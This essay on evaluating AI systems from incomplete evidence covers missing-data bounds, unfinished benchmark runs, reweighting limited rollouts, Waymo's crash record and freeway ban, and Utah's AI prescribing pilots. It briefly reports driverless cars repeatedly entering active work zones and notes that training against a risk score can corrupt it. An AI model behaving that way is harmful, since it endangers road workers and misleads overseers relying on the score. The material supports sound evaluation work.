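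When a request rarely elicits a harmful answer, estimating how often it does can take thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling from an altered, less safe copy of the model. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their method requires white-box access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only inputs and outputs. It searches for rare failures by repeatedly keeping the prompts with the worst results and generating similar ones. However, it starts from artificial prompts, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues caution that its probabilities aren't estimates of how often a failure will occur in real use.

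Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they acknowledged that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. The forecast can be wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 will probably be missing from a test set of 1,000, but will appear about 100 times in a million uses. If the model handles that kind badly, a line fitted to the other requests will not predict those failures.

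Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this weakness in practice. Using real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models so that the line fits better, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They also warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. Developers can train models this way, but few outside evaluators can.

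An evaluator of the hypothetical assistant could make separate forecasts for chat and the API, then check each against the riskiest results in a larger set of held-out tests. Neither forecast would apply to the business agents, which receive different requests and have tools that the chat app lacks.

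## Bound the result for the parts that were not tested

The chat and API tests give no results for 30% of the assistant's tasks. The reason those results are missing determines what an evaluator can conclude about those tasks.

### Three kinds of missing results

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians still use the three categories it introduced, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains for a wider audience.

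Results are missing completely at random if each one had the same chance of going missing. A server failure comes close to this if it deletes 40 of the 400 API results regardless of the task or the answer. The evaluator can use the other 360 and loses only a little precision.

Results are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded, which is a weaker condition than the name suggests. Suppose the evaluator ran out of time after finishing most of the short API tasks but few of the long ones. If long tasks fail more often, the average failure rate among the finished tasks is too low. But the log shows each task's length, so if the long tasks the evaluator skipped resemble the long tasks it ran, it can calculate a failure rate for each length and reweight the results to match the full set of tasks.

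Results are "missing not at random" if, even among tasks that look alike in the records, the chance that a result is missing depends on what it would have been. For example, a test computer that crashes whenever the model writes a runaway program loses mostly bad answers. A developer that looks at its own results and withholds its worst product creates the same problem on a larger scale.

Evaluators should put the business agents in this last category unless they have a good reason not to, because the developer already had its own test results when it refused access.

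The chat and API results can't show how often the business agents make serious errors. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), a US guide to trials in which patients drop out, warns that observed data can never rule out a difference between the missing results and the observed ones, because very different assumptions about the missing results can fit the observed ones equally well. The evaluator would have the same 1,400 test results whether the business agents made serious errors in 1% of their tasks or in 40%.

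An evaluator can check whether the missing results are related to anything in the records. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps had no apparent relationship to a model's size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models. That was reasonable with only 4% of the models affected, but the check could not have shown whether models tended to lack the scores on which they would have done badly.

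### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers routinely assume data are missing at random with little reason to believe it. The assumption is most clearly justified in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides what goes unobserved. He recommends starting with no assumption about the missing results.

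The overall error rate is an average of two parts, weighted by their shares of use:

overall rate = tested share × tested rate + untested share × untested rate

The evaluator has an estimate of everything except the untested rate, which must lie between 0% and 100%. Putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

lowest overall rate = tested share × tested rate

highest overall rate = tested share × tested rate + untested share

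For the invented assistant, the lowest possible rate is 0.7 × 2% = 1.4%, and the highest is 1.4% + 30% = 31.4%. The gap between the two always equals the untested share, here 30 percentage points.

The bounds assume nothing about the missing results, but they depend on the shares of tasks, which the developer supplied and nobody has checked. If business agents and internal use made up 40% of tasks, and the tested rate were still 2%, the range would run from 1.2% to 41.2%.

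### What each assumption buys

An evaluator can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. It therefore makes sense to add assumptions one at a time and publish the range after each one.

| Assumption about the untested part | Overall error rate | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 31.4% | The shares are unchecked |
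| Its error rate is at least as high as the tested part's | 2.0% to 31.4% | The developer may have withheld it for unrelated reasons |
| Its error rate is also at most five times the tested part's | 2.0% to 4.4% | Long agent jobs offer many chances to go wrong |
| Its error rate is the same as the tested part's | 2.0% | The developer chose the gap |

Five times 2% is 10%. At that rate, the untested 30% of tasks add 3 percentage points to the 1.4% from the tested part, for a total of 4.4%. The assumed factor of five accounts for nearly all the narrowing of the bound, so the argument for it deserves the closest scrutiny.

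The evaluator has to base that argument on knowledge of how the product works and who uses it, because the test results can't supply it. API tasks already go wrong 4.5 times as often as chat tasks, so a factor of five isn't far outside what the evaluator has seen. If an agent had an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error at each of 30 steps, 14% of its jobs would contain at least one, which is seven times the tested rate.

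Manski also describes a way to combine incomplete evidence from several groups that should have the same underlying rate. Suppose three business customers each show the evaluator part of their logs for the agents:

| Customer | Share of jobs in the logs shown | Error rate in those logs | Worst-case bounds for all the customer's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% | 3.2% to 23.2% |
| B | 95% | 6% | 5.7% to 10.7% |
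| C | 60% | 15% | 9.0% to 49.0% |

If the agents' true error rate is the same for all three customers, it must lie within all three ranges, which means between 9.0% and 10.7%. Customer C showed the least and has the widest range, but its logs set the lower limit. The assumption of a common rate is the weak point, because customers give their agents different tools and work. If the ranges had not overlapped, the evaluator would have known that the assumption was false.

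### The tipping point

Instead of defending a particular guess about the untested part, an evaluator can calculate how bad that part would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a buyer will accept the assistant only if at most 5% of all tasks end in a serious error. The limit is reached when

1.4% + 0.3 × untested rate = 5%

so the untested rate at the tipping point is 3.6% ÷ 0.3 = 12%, or six times the tested rate. A buyer who knows nothing about statistics but a good deal about business software can form a view on whether 12% is plausible.

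The untested 30% consists of internal use and the business agents, and many combinations of their error rates would reach the limit. If internal use had the same 2% rate as the tested part, the agents could go wrong in up to 17% of their tasks. If internal use had a 10% rate, the agents could go wrong in only 13%. Agents with 30 risky steps, which go wrong in 14% of their tasks, would keep the assistant within the limit as long as internal use had a rate below 8%.

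The National Research Council recommends a similar exercise for clinical trials. The analyst picks a difference between the missing and observed averages, recalculates the result, and repeats this for every difference that seems plausible. For the assistant:

overall rate = 2% + 0.3 × difference

A difference of zero corresponds to results missing at random, and a difference of 10 percentage points is the tipping point. For yes-or-no outcomes, the guide suggests comparing odds rather than rates, because multiplying a rate can push it above 100%. Multiplying a rate of 30% by five gives 150%, while multiplying its odds by five gives a rate of 68%.

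These calculations treat the tested rate of 2% as exact, although its 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 2.9%. Using this interval barely changes the worst-case range, which becomes 0.9% to 32.0%. The tipping point changes more, falling from 12% to about 10% if the true tested rate is 2.9%. The result under the five-times assumption is affected most, because any error in the tested rate is multiplied by five in the untested part. Its upper limit rises from 4.4% to just over 6%, which is more than the buyer will accept.

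More chat and API tests would reduce this sampling error, but even a million would leave the worst-case range 30 points wide. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point about surveys and trials, where a larger sample doesn't help if some of its results will also be missing.

### Unfinished runs

Results also go missing inside the part the evaluator can test. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 programming tasks. The model solves 45 and fails 35, and the other 20 produce no ordinary result: 12 run out of time, 5 stop because a server crashes, and the model refuses 3. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with those 20:

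| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 45 of 80, or 56% |
| Count them as failures | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Count them as successes | 65 of 100, or 65% |
| Count timeouts and refusals as failures, and drop the server crashes | 45 of 95, or 47% |

The worst-case bounds are 45% and 65%. If the evaluator counts timeouts and refusals as the model's failures, only the five server crashes remain uncertain, and the bounds narrow to 45% and 50%.

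Published benchmarks use different rules. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts timeouts and crashes as failures and calls this conservative. This is conservative when judging whether a model is good enough to use. In a test of dangerous hacking ability, however, it makes the model look safer, and the cautious figure would be 65%.

*EverydayBench* (2026) excludes attempts that time out or break down, and it retries until one run finishes cleanly. This can overstate how often an unreliable agent succeeds. If an agent finishes half its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, its score under this rule will be about 80%, but a user who tries once will have a 40% chance of success.

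In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, the evaluators retry anything that fails before the agent starts work. After that, they mark whatever the agent leaves behind, so that the agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage stops the marking software from running, the agent gets zero.

Grading the work a timed-out agent leaves behind is better than assuming it failed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed runs of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench and found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs that were graded had passed. Timeouts were also the main way the weakest agents failed, so excluding timed-out runs would have helped those agents most. The same analysis excluded about 27% of all runs as infrastructure failures, a large enough share that the exclusion may have affected the results.

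Infrastructure failures may look random when they aren't. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs hit infrastructure errors. With three times the resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping the crashed runs would therefore have inflated the score.

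Rerunning everything with generous limits fixes the crashes but can also make the test easier. Without any limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits, partly because the model could use methods that needed a lot of memory.

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, faults at the companies that provide access to models are the biggest source of evaluation errors, and they affect newer models most. A new model may therefore lose to an old one partly because its connection was worse. A rough rule for clinical trials from the National Research Council is that missing data have probably ruined a comparison if their rate is two to three times the difference between the groups. By that rule, having 20% of runs unfinished would cast doubt on a lead of 10 points or less.

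Evaluators can avoid many of these disputes by accounting for every run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) lists 768 scored runs for its main group of agents and 414 unscored ones with the reason for each, including 215 in which the connection to the model failed repeatedly. Runs were selected for scoring based on when they finished and whether they were valid, not on how well the agent did. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage as the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In one set of experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs were scored, so the missing runs could change an overall success rate by only about half a percentage point.

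### Predicting the missing scores

Researchers sometimes predict the missing scores in a table from the rest. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) studied rankings of language systems in which some systems had no score for an entire task. Other researchers had dealt with this by discarding data or ignoring tasks.

Himmi and colleagues converted the scores on each task into a ranking. If system A beat system B and nobody had tested system C, C could have come first, second or third. They gave each possibility equal weight, worked out how often each system would beat each of the others, and added up the results across tasks. When they deleted some scores from complete tables, their rankings stayed closer to the originals than rankings based on the average of the remaining scores.

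But the scores were deleted at random, whereas a developer may withhold a result because its system came last. That developer would gain from this method, since giving equal weight to every position puts the system in the middle on average. A ranking also can't show whether an error rate is above 5%.

Other methods predict the score itself. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 of them on 19 benchmarks. Each method was given complete results for some models and had to estimate the scores of others from at most 50 questions. The simplest method took the average score on 50 random questions. The others also used the complete results from other models.

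| Method | Average error when the new models resembled the old | Average error when the new models were stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Best learned method for similar models | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Learned prediction, corrected using the 50 answers | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Prediction helped when the old and new models came from the same mix. When the old models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%, the method that had done best had almost three times the error of the plain average. The corrected method avoided this failure because it checked its predictions against the new model's answers to a random set of questions, but its advantage was small for the stronger models.

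An evaluator with no access to the business agents can't make that correction. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a model has no results on a task and its performance must be predicted from its answers to other tasks and other models' answers to the missing one. For the assistant, that would mean combining its chat and API results with tests of competitors' agents. This could produce a sensible guess for planning, but it assumes that chat and agent performance are related in the same way for this assistant as for its competitors. A developer that withheld its agent results after seeing them may know that this assumption is false.

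*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tries to estimate how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much prediction methods disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the methods may also agree because they all rely on the same false assumption.

### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A range as wide as 1.4% to 31.4% looks like a failure, and statisticians have objected to such ranges for decades. As Manski recounts, William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954. By 1977, Cochran thought it allowed for errors too large for the results to be useful.

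Manski replies that a wide range accurately describes what researchers can conclude from the data without further assumptions. Those who replace it with an exact figure have added an assumption, often one they couldn't defend, without learning anything more. They do this because other scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple, definite answers. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the range, and then argue about which assumptions to add.

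He is right about where the width comes from, but the buyer still has to decide whether to use the assistant. For that decision, the tipping point is usually more helpful than the bounds. The bounds are most useful when the gap is small, as with a handful of crashed runs, or when a claim fails even in the best case. If the developer had claimed that serious errors occur in fewer than 0.5% of tasks, the evaluator could reject that claim without knowing anything about the agents, because the lowest possible rate is 0.9% even after allowing for sampling error.

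The National Research Council's guide allows a trial's main analysis to assume that data are missing at random, but requires reports to show how the result changes under other assumptions. It also calls for those assumptions to be stated plainly enough for doctors to judge them. This works well for trials, where patients usually drop out for their own reasons and have no stake in the published result. When a developer with a stake in the result chose what would go untested, an evaluator has less justification for making "missing at random" the main analysis, and should consider a wider range of alternatives.

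The guide also recommends contacting a random sample of the patients who dropped out. Evaluators can similarly ask to test a random sample of the untested uses, and the sample needn't be large. Suppose the developer lets the evaluator run 50 randomly chosen business-agent tasks, and three end in serious errors. The 95% interval for the agents' error rate would be wide, from about 1.3% to 16.5%. But the highest plausible rate for the whole assistant, without assuming anything about internal use, would fall from 31.4% to 1.4% + 0.2 × 16.5% + 10% = 14.7%. Running another 50 chat tests instead would hardly have changed the 31.4% figure.

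## Extend results from a limited rollout to wider use

Developers often release a system in a few cities, or to a few hundred customers, before they offer it to everyone, so they have a record of real use when they want to expand. In some ways this record is better evidence than a test, because real people set the tasks and live with the results. But an evaluator can't draw a random sample of uses that don't exist yet, and the developer chose who got the system first. It may have picked the places and customers where it expected the system to do well.

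### Reweighting

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant adds a tool that drafts contracts. It gives the tool to 20 law firms it chose and shares the results for 1,000 contracts with the evaluator. There are serious errors in 8 of the 800 standard contracts and in 20 of the 200 negotiated ones, which are harder to draft. The developer now wants to sell the tool to all law firms, where a much larger share of contracts are negotiated.

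| Kind of contract | Error rate | Share of the rollout | Share of wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (easy) | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Negotiated (hard) | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The overall error rates are weighted averages:

rollout: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

wider use: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

In wider use, the tool does no worse on either kind of contract, but a larger share of the contracts are negotiated ones, which are harder. Statisticians call this calculation reweighting, because it changes how much each result counts. Each negotiated contract from the rollout now counts three times as much as before (60% ÷ 20%), and each standard one counts half as much. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 200 negotiated contracts, and its 95% margin of error grows from about 1 percentage point to about 2.5. The 60% and 40% shares are also forecasts, usually the developer's. If negotiated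 contracts turned out to be 70% of wider use, the error rate would be 7.3%.

Reweighting gives the right error rate for wider use only if the records show every difference between the rollout and wider use that affects that rate, and if every kind of case in wider use also occurs in the rollout.

Unrecorded differences can make the estimate for wider use wrong. Suppose the 20 firms gave the tool mostly to experienced lawyers, who write clear instructions. On negotiated contracts, the tool makes serious errors 8% of the time for experienced lawyers and 28% of the time for trainees. Experienced lawyers drafted 90% of the negotiated contracts in the rollout, so the average was 10%. If trainees draft half of them in wider use, the average rises to 18%, and the overall error rate is 11.2% rather than 6.4%. An evaluator who knows each lawyer's experience can split the negotiated contracts into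 two rows and calculate the correct rate. If the logs don't include experience, the evaluator can't detect the mistake from them.

A missing kind of case is easier to notice. If 10% of wider use will be contracts in French and the rollout had none, the evaluator has no French results to give extra weight to. It can report 6.4% for the other contracts and worst-case bounds of 5.8% to 15.8% for all contracts. Two French contracts in the rollout would hardly help, since each would have to count 50 times.

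### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection that depends on unrecorded factors. Economists wanted to know what wages people could earn but could observe them only for people with jobs, and those who expected low wages were more likely to stay out of work. Heckman modelled who gets observed together with what their outcome is.

Suppose law firms apply for the drafting tool and the developer accepts some of them. In a simple version of the model,

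average for accepted firms = average for all applicants + c × λ

Here c measures how closely the developer's unrecorded reasons for accepting a firm are related to the outcome, and it is zero if they are unrelated. The number λ depends only on the share of applicants the developer accepted. It is about 0.2 if the developer accepted 90% and about 0.8 if it accepted half.

Suppose the developer accepted 90% of applicants in the north but only 50% in the south, where it had fewer support staff. Errors cost the accepted firms an average of $96 a month in the north and $84 in the south. Accepted firms lost less where the developer was more selective, which suggests that it picked firms where errors would cost less. If "average" is the mean monthly cost for all applicants and c measures the effect of selection, the two equations are 96 = average + 0.2c and 84 = average + 0.8c. Solving them gives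 c = −20 and an average of $100.

The answer depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the rollout. The staff shortage must have affected which firms got the tool but not what errors cost them, and firms in the two regions must otherwise be alike. If southern firms handle smaller contracts, the same two figures could arise without selection bias. The usual version of the model also assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a bell curve. The evaluator also needs to know how many firms the developer turned away.

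Developers tend to choose customers for reasons closely tied to how well the product will work, so evaluators seldom have anything as helpful as a staff shortage to work with. The model is then mostly useful for trying different values of c. A developer with more applicants than places could avoid the problem by choosing among them by lottery.

### How much a large record is worth

A record of a million cases can look too big to be badly wrong. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows how little protection size gives:

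error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

The error is the difference between the average in the record and the average for the whole population. The share of the population in the record is f. The standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies from case to case. The correlation is between a case's outcome and whether that case is in the record, and it is close to zero when cases enter the record at random.

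The formula is an algebraic identity that assumes only that the recorded outcomes are accurate. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between the outcome and being observed, divided by f. That covariance is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Being observed is coded as 1 for observed cases and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula.

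Suppose a developer has a million records from a population of 100 million, so f is 1%, and the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible. Then √((1 − f)/f) is √99, or about 10, so the error is about half a standard deviation. A random sample of n cases typically misses by one standard deviation divided by √n, which is also half a standard deviation when n is 4. The million records are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of four. Even records for half of the population would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

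Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between whether people reported their voting plans in a 2016 survey and whether they planned to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error would be so small that the range it gave would almost certainly miss the true figure.

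For rare outcomes, even smaller correlations can make an estimate much less accurate. Suppose 2% of an assistant's 100 million tasks end in a serious error, and the developer has records of a million tasks. If tasks with serious errors are half as likely as the rest to be recorded, the error rate in the records will be about 1%. The correlation between being recorded and ending in a serious error is only about −0.007, but the million records estimate the error rate about as accurately as a random sample of 200 tasks would. The correlation can't go below −0.014 here, because at that point the records contain no serious errors.

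Evaluators can't calculate the correlation from the record alone, but Meng points out that pollsters can calculate it after an election and use it as a guide to the next one. Similarly, evaluators could compare a product's error rate in its limited rollout with its rate after expansion, and use the difference as a guide to the same developer's next rollout.

### Half of Facebook's US users

A gap in the record can go unnoticed. Facebook gave academics a huge data set on how people viewed, clicked and shared web links, through a research consortium called Social Science One. Researchers had used it in numerous studies over two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data set covered only about half of Facebook's US users. It left out people who hadn't engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

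Reweighting couldn't have fixed this, because the data contained none of the missing people. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem when the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Evaluators can run a similar check by comparing totals in the data they receive with a figure from another source.

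In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis after Facebook supplied the missing half of the data. The measured share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, because the omitted users clicked on fake news much less.

But a representative panel put the true share at only 2.5%. Most of the remaining difference arose because the data included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to be shared that way. Facebook had disclosed this limit, so researchers could allow for it, even though it distorted the result more than the hidden gap did. When Allen and colleagues applied the same filter to the panel in their original study, they got 7%. They wondered whether the remaining difference between 7% and 10% arose because people used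 phones rather than computers, but it came from the missing users.

Facebook left these people out by accident, which made the company look worse than it should have. An evaluator who looks only for gaps that make the developer look better would have missed this one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes one of the most detailed safety records of any AI system in wide use. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, using information from several sources:

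| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | Reports that a federal order requires from every operator of driverless cars, and that the regulator publishes |
| Severity of the worst crashes | Police reports, obtained through public records requests |
| Miles driven, in total and by area | Waymo only |
| Crashes and miles of human drivers | State police and traffic records |

The order comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent. It covers even crashes that cause only minor damage. Waymo lists the official identification number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check which ones it included. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because the police data on human drivers also exclude them.

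The mileage is harder to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analysed 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from several companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. Still, Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury-crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

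A fair comparison must also account for where the cars drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. If a taxi company does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Waymo makes this adjustment by reweighting human crash rates across many small areas in each city.

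Waymo can't adjust the human crash rate for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. It does raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates nobody reports to the police.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate is adjusted upward for unreported crashes, and without that adjustment the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%, with no such adjustment. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. It hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

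### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent cars. The study addresses the objection about old cars, and Waymo's reply is reasonable for a question about public health, but neither shows that a careful driver would be safer in a Waymo.

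Driverless taxis also drive empty some of the time, so they can have fewer injuries without having fewer crashes. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The airbag figures are more convincing evidence, since Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo is less persuasive about software versions. It pools results from every version since it began driving without people at the wheel, because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. But passengers ride with the current version, and if that version were twice as dangerous as the one before, the pooled rate would barely move at first. For the safety of each release, Waymo refers readers to its internal approval process.

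### Why the result doesn't carry over to freeways

The 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's injury-crash rate was fairly similar in all five, at 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. The human rate varied much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In a similar sixth city, an evaluator could reasonably expect a large reduction, but not 82% in particular.

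Extending the results to freeways is a bigger step, because the comparison leaves them out entirely. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Its cars may not do as well on freeways as on busy streets, even though freeways have no traffic lights or pedestrians. In Waymo's own breakdown by crash type, nearly half of the injury crashes it avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which freeways mostly don't have. Without those crashes and the ones involving pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction falls to about 67%. For rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways, it was only 48%. All of these figures come from surface streets, where speeds are lower.

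On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved Highway Patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The department called the cars' repeated driving into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

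Waymo complied with California's ban and also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It had opened freeways in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on surface streets continued.

The 82% figure didn't cover freeways, so the order doesn't contradict it. The order also doesn't show that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers on freeways. A car that enters a closed work zone without hitting anything endangers road workers, but it doesn't count as a crash. To judge freeway driving, an evaluator would have needed data from freeways and a measure that covers more than crashes.

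The order does weaken another of Waymo's arguments. Waymo says that good results after release build confidence in its approval process, and so in getting similar results in new areas. Relying on the process is more careful than assuming that the new roads are like the old ones. But Waymo says it puts every release through that process, so the freeway software presumably passed. The department found that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. The process may still work well for new cities, but it had missed the same kind of problem on freeways twice.

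### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients, who answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and that the pilot covers only adults without severe acne. Waymo's record accumulated as its service grew, whereas in Utah the company and the state set in advance how many patients the AI must treat before physicians loosen their review.

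ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

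To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO's account differs in places, mentioning one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. An evaluator should work from the safety protocol attached to the state's agreement, because that version binds the company.

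The agreement target is a fairly good test for common mistakes. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. A good system can also miss the target. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true figure is 96%, the AI would have about a one in five chance of falling short.

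Serious harm is much harder to detect with these numbers. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the zero-failure bound of 3 ÷ n puts the rate probably below 3%. That bound applies to the AI and two physicians working together, since the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone takes it. Only the second stage tests what happens when the AI prescribes alone. If none of the 500 patients in that stage is seriously harmed, the rate is probably below 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of completing the stage without a case of serious harm. A reaction that takes months to appear could also be missed, because the company says the second stage may last as little as eight weeks.

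A pilot of this size may be enough for acne creams. Doctors have used them for decades, so the pilot mainly has to show that the AI picks suitable ones and recognises patients it shouldn't treat. The same pilot would be far too small for a drug that can kill if the AI chooses the wrong dose.

In the third stage, physicians will review every case with a reported side effect, but only a tenth of the rest. If the AI made five bad mistakes in a month and none of those patients reported a side effect, the sample would miss all five 59% of the time. Such mistakes might include treating a rash as acne because it looks similar.

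The state also depends on the company for most of what it knows. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the monthly reports cover "the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". State-vetted outside auditors can check these reports, because the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla give them patient-level data with identities removed. The agreement also makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the product.

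An earlier Utah pilot shows that a schedule of stages doesn't resolve every dispute. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Clinicians were to review the first 250 renewals, then review a 10% sample, and eventually do only random audits, according to HLTH (2026). Finding no serious errors in 250 renewals would put the rate of such errors below about 1.2%. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports. By then it had agreed with Doctronic to change what data the company collected, starting with core safety measures, as the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains. On 20 April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

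Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to offer the acne service to patients as young as 13 if the results are good. Because the pilot admits only adults, it will produce no results for teenagers that an evaluator could reweight. Nolla could repeat the first stage with 100 teenagers, with physicians approving their prescriptions before the AI prescribed to anyone that young on its own.

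## Allow for what the developer chooses to show

In a limited rollout, the developer picks the customers and can also pick which of its results outsiders see. For example, the developer of the invented assistant has tested its business agents but refuses to share the results. Economists have studied refusals like this for decades, mostly between sellers and buyers, and their models help an evaluator judge how much to infer from one.

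### Why silence can count as bad news

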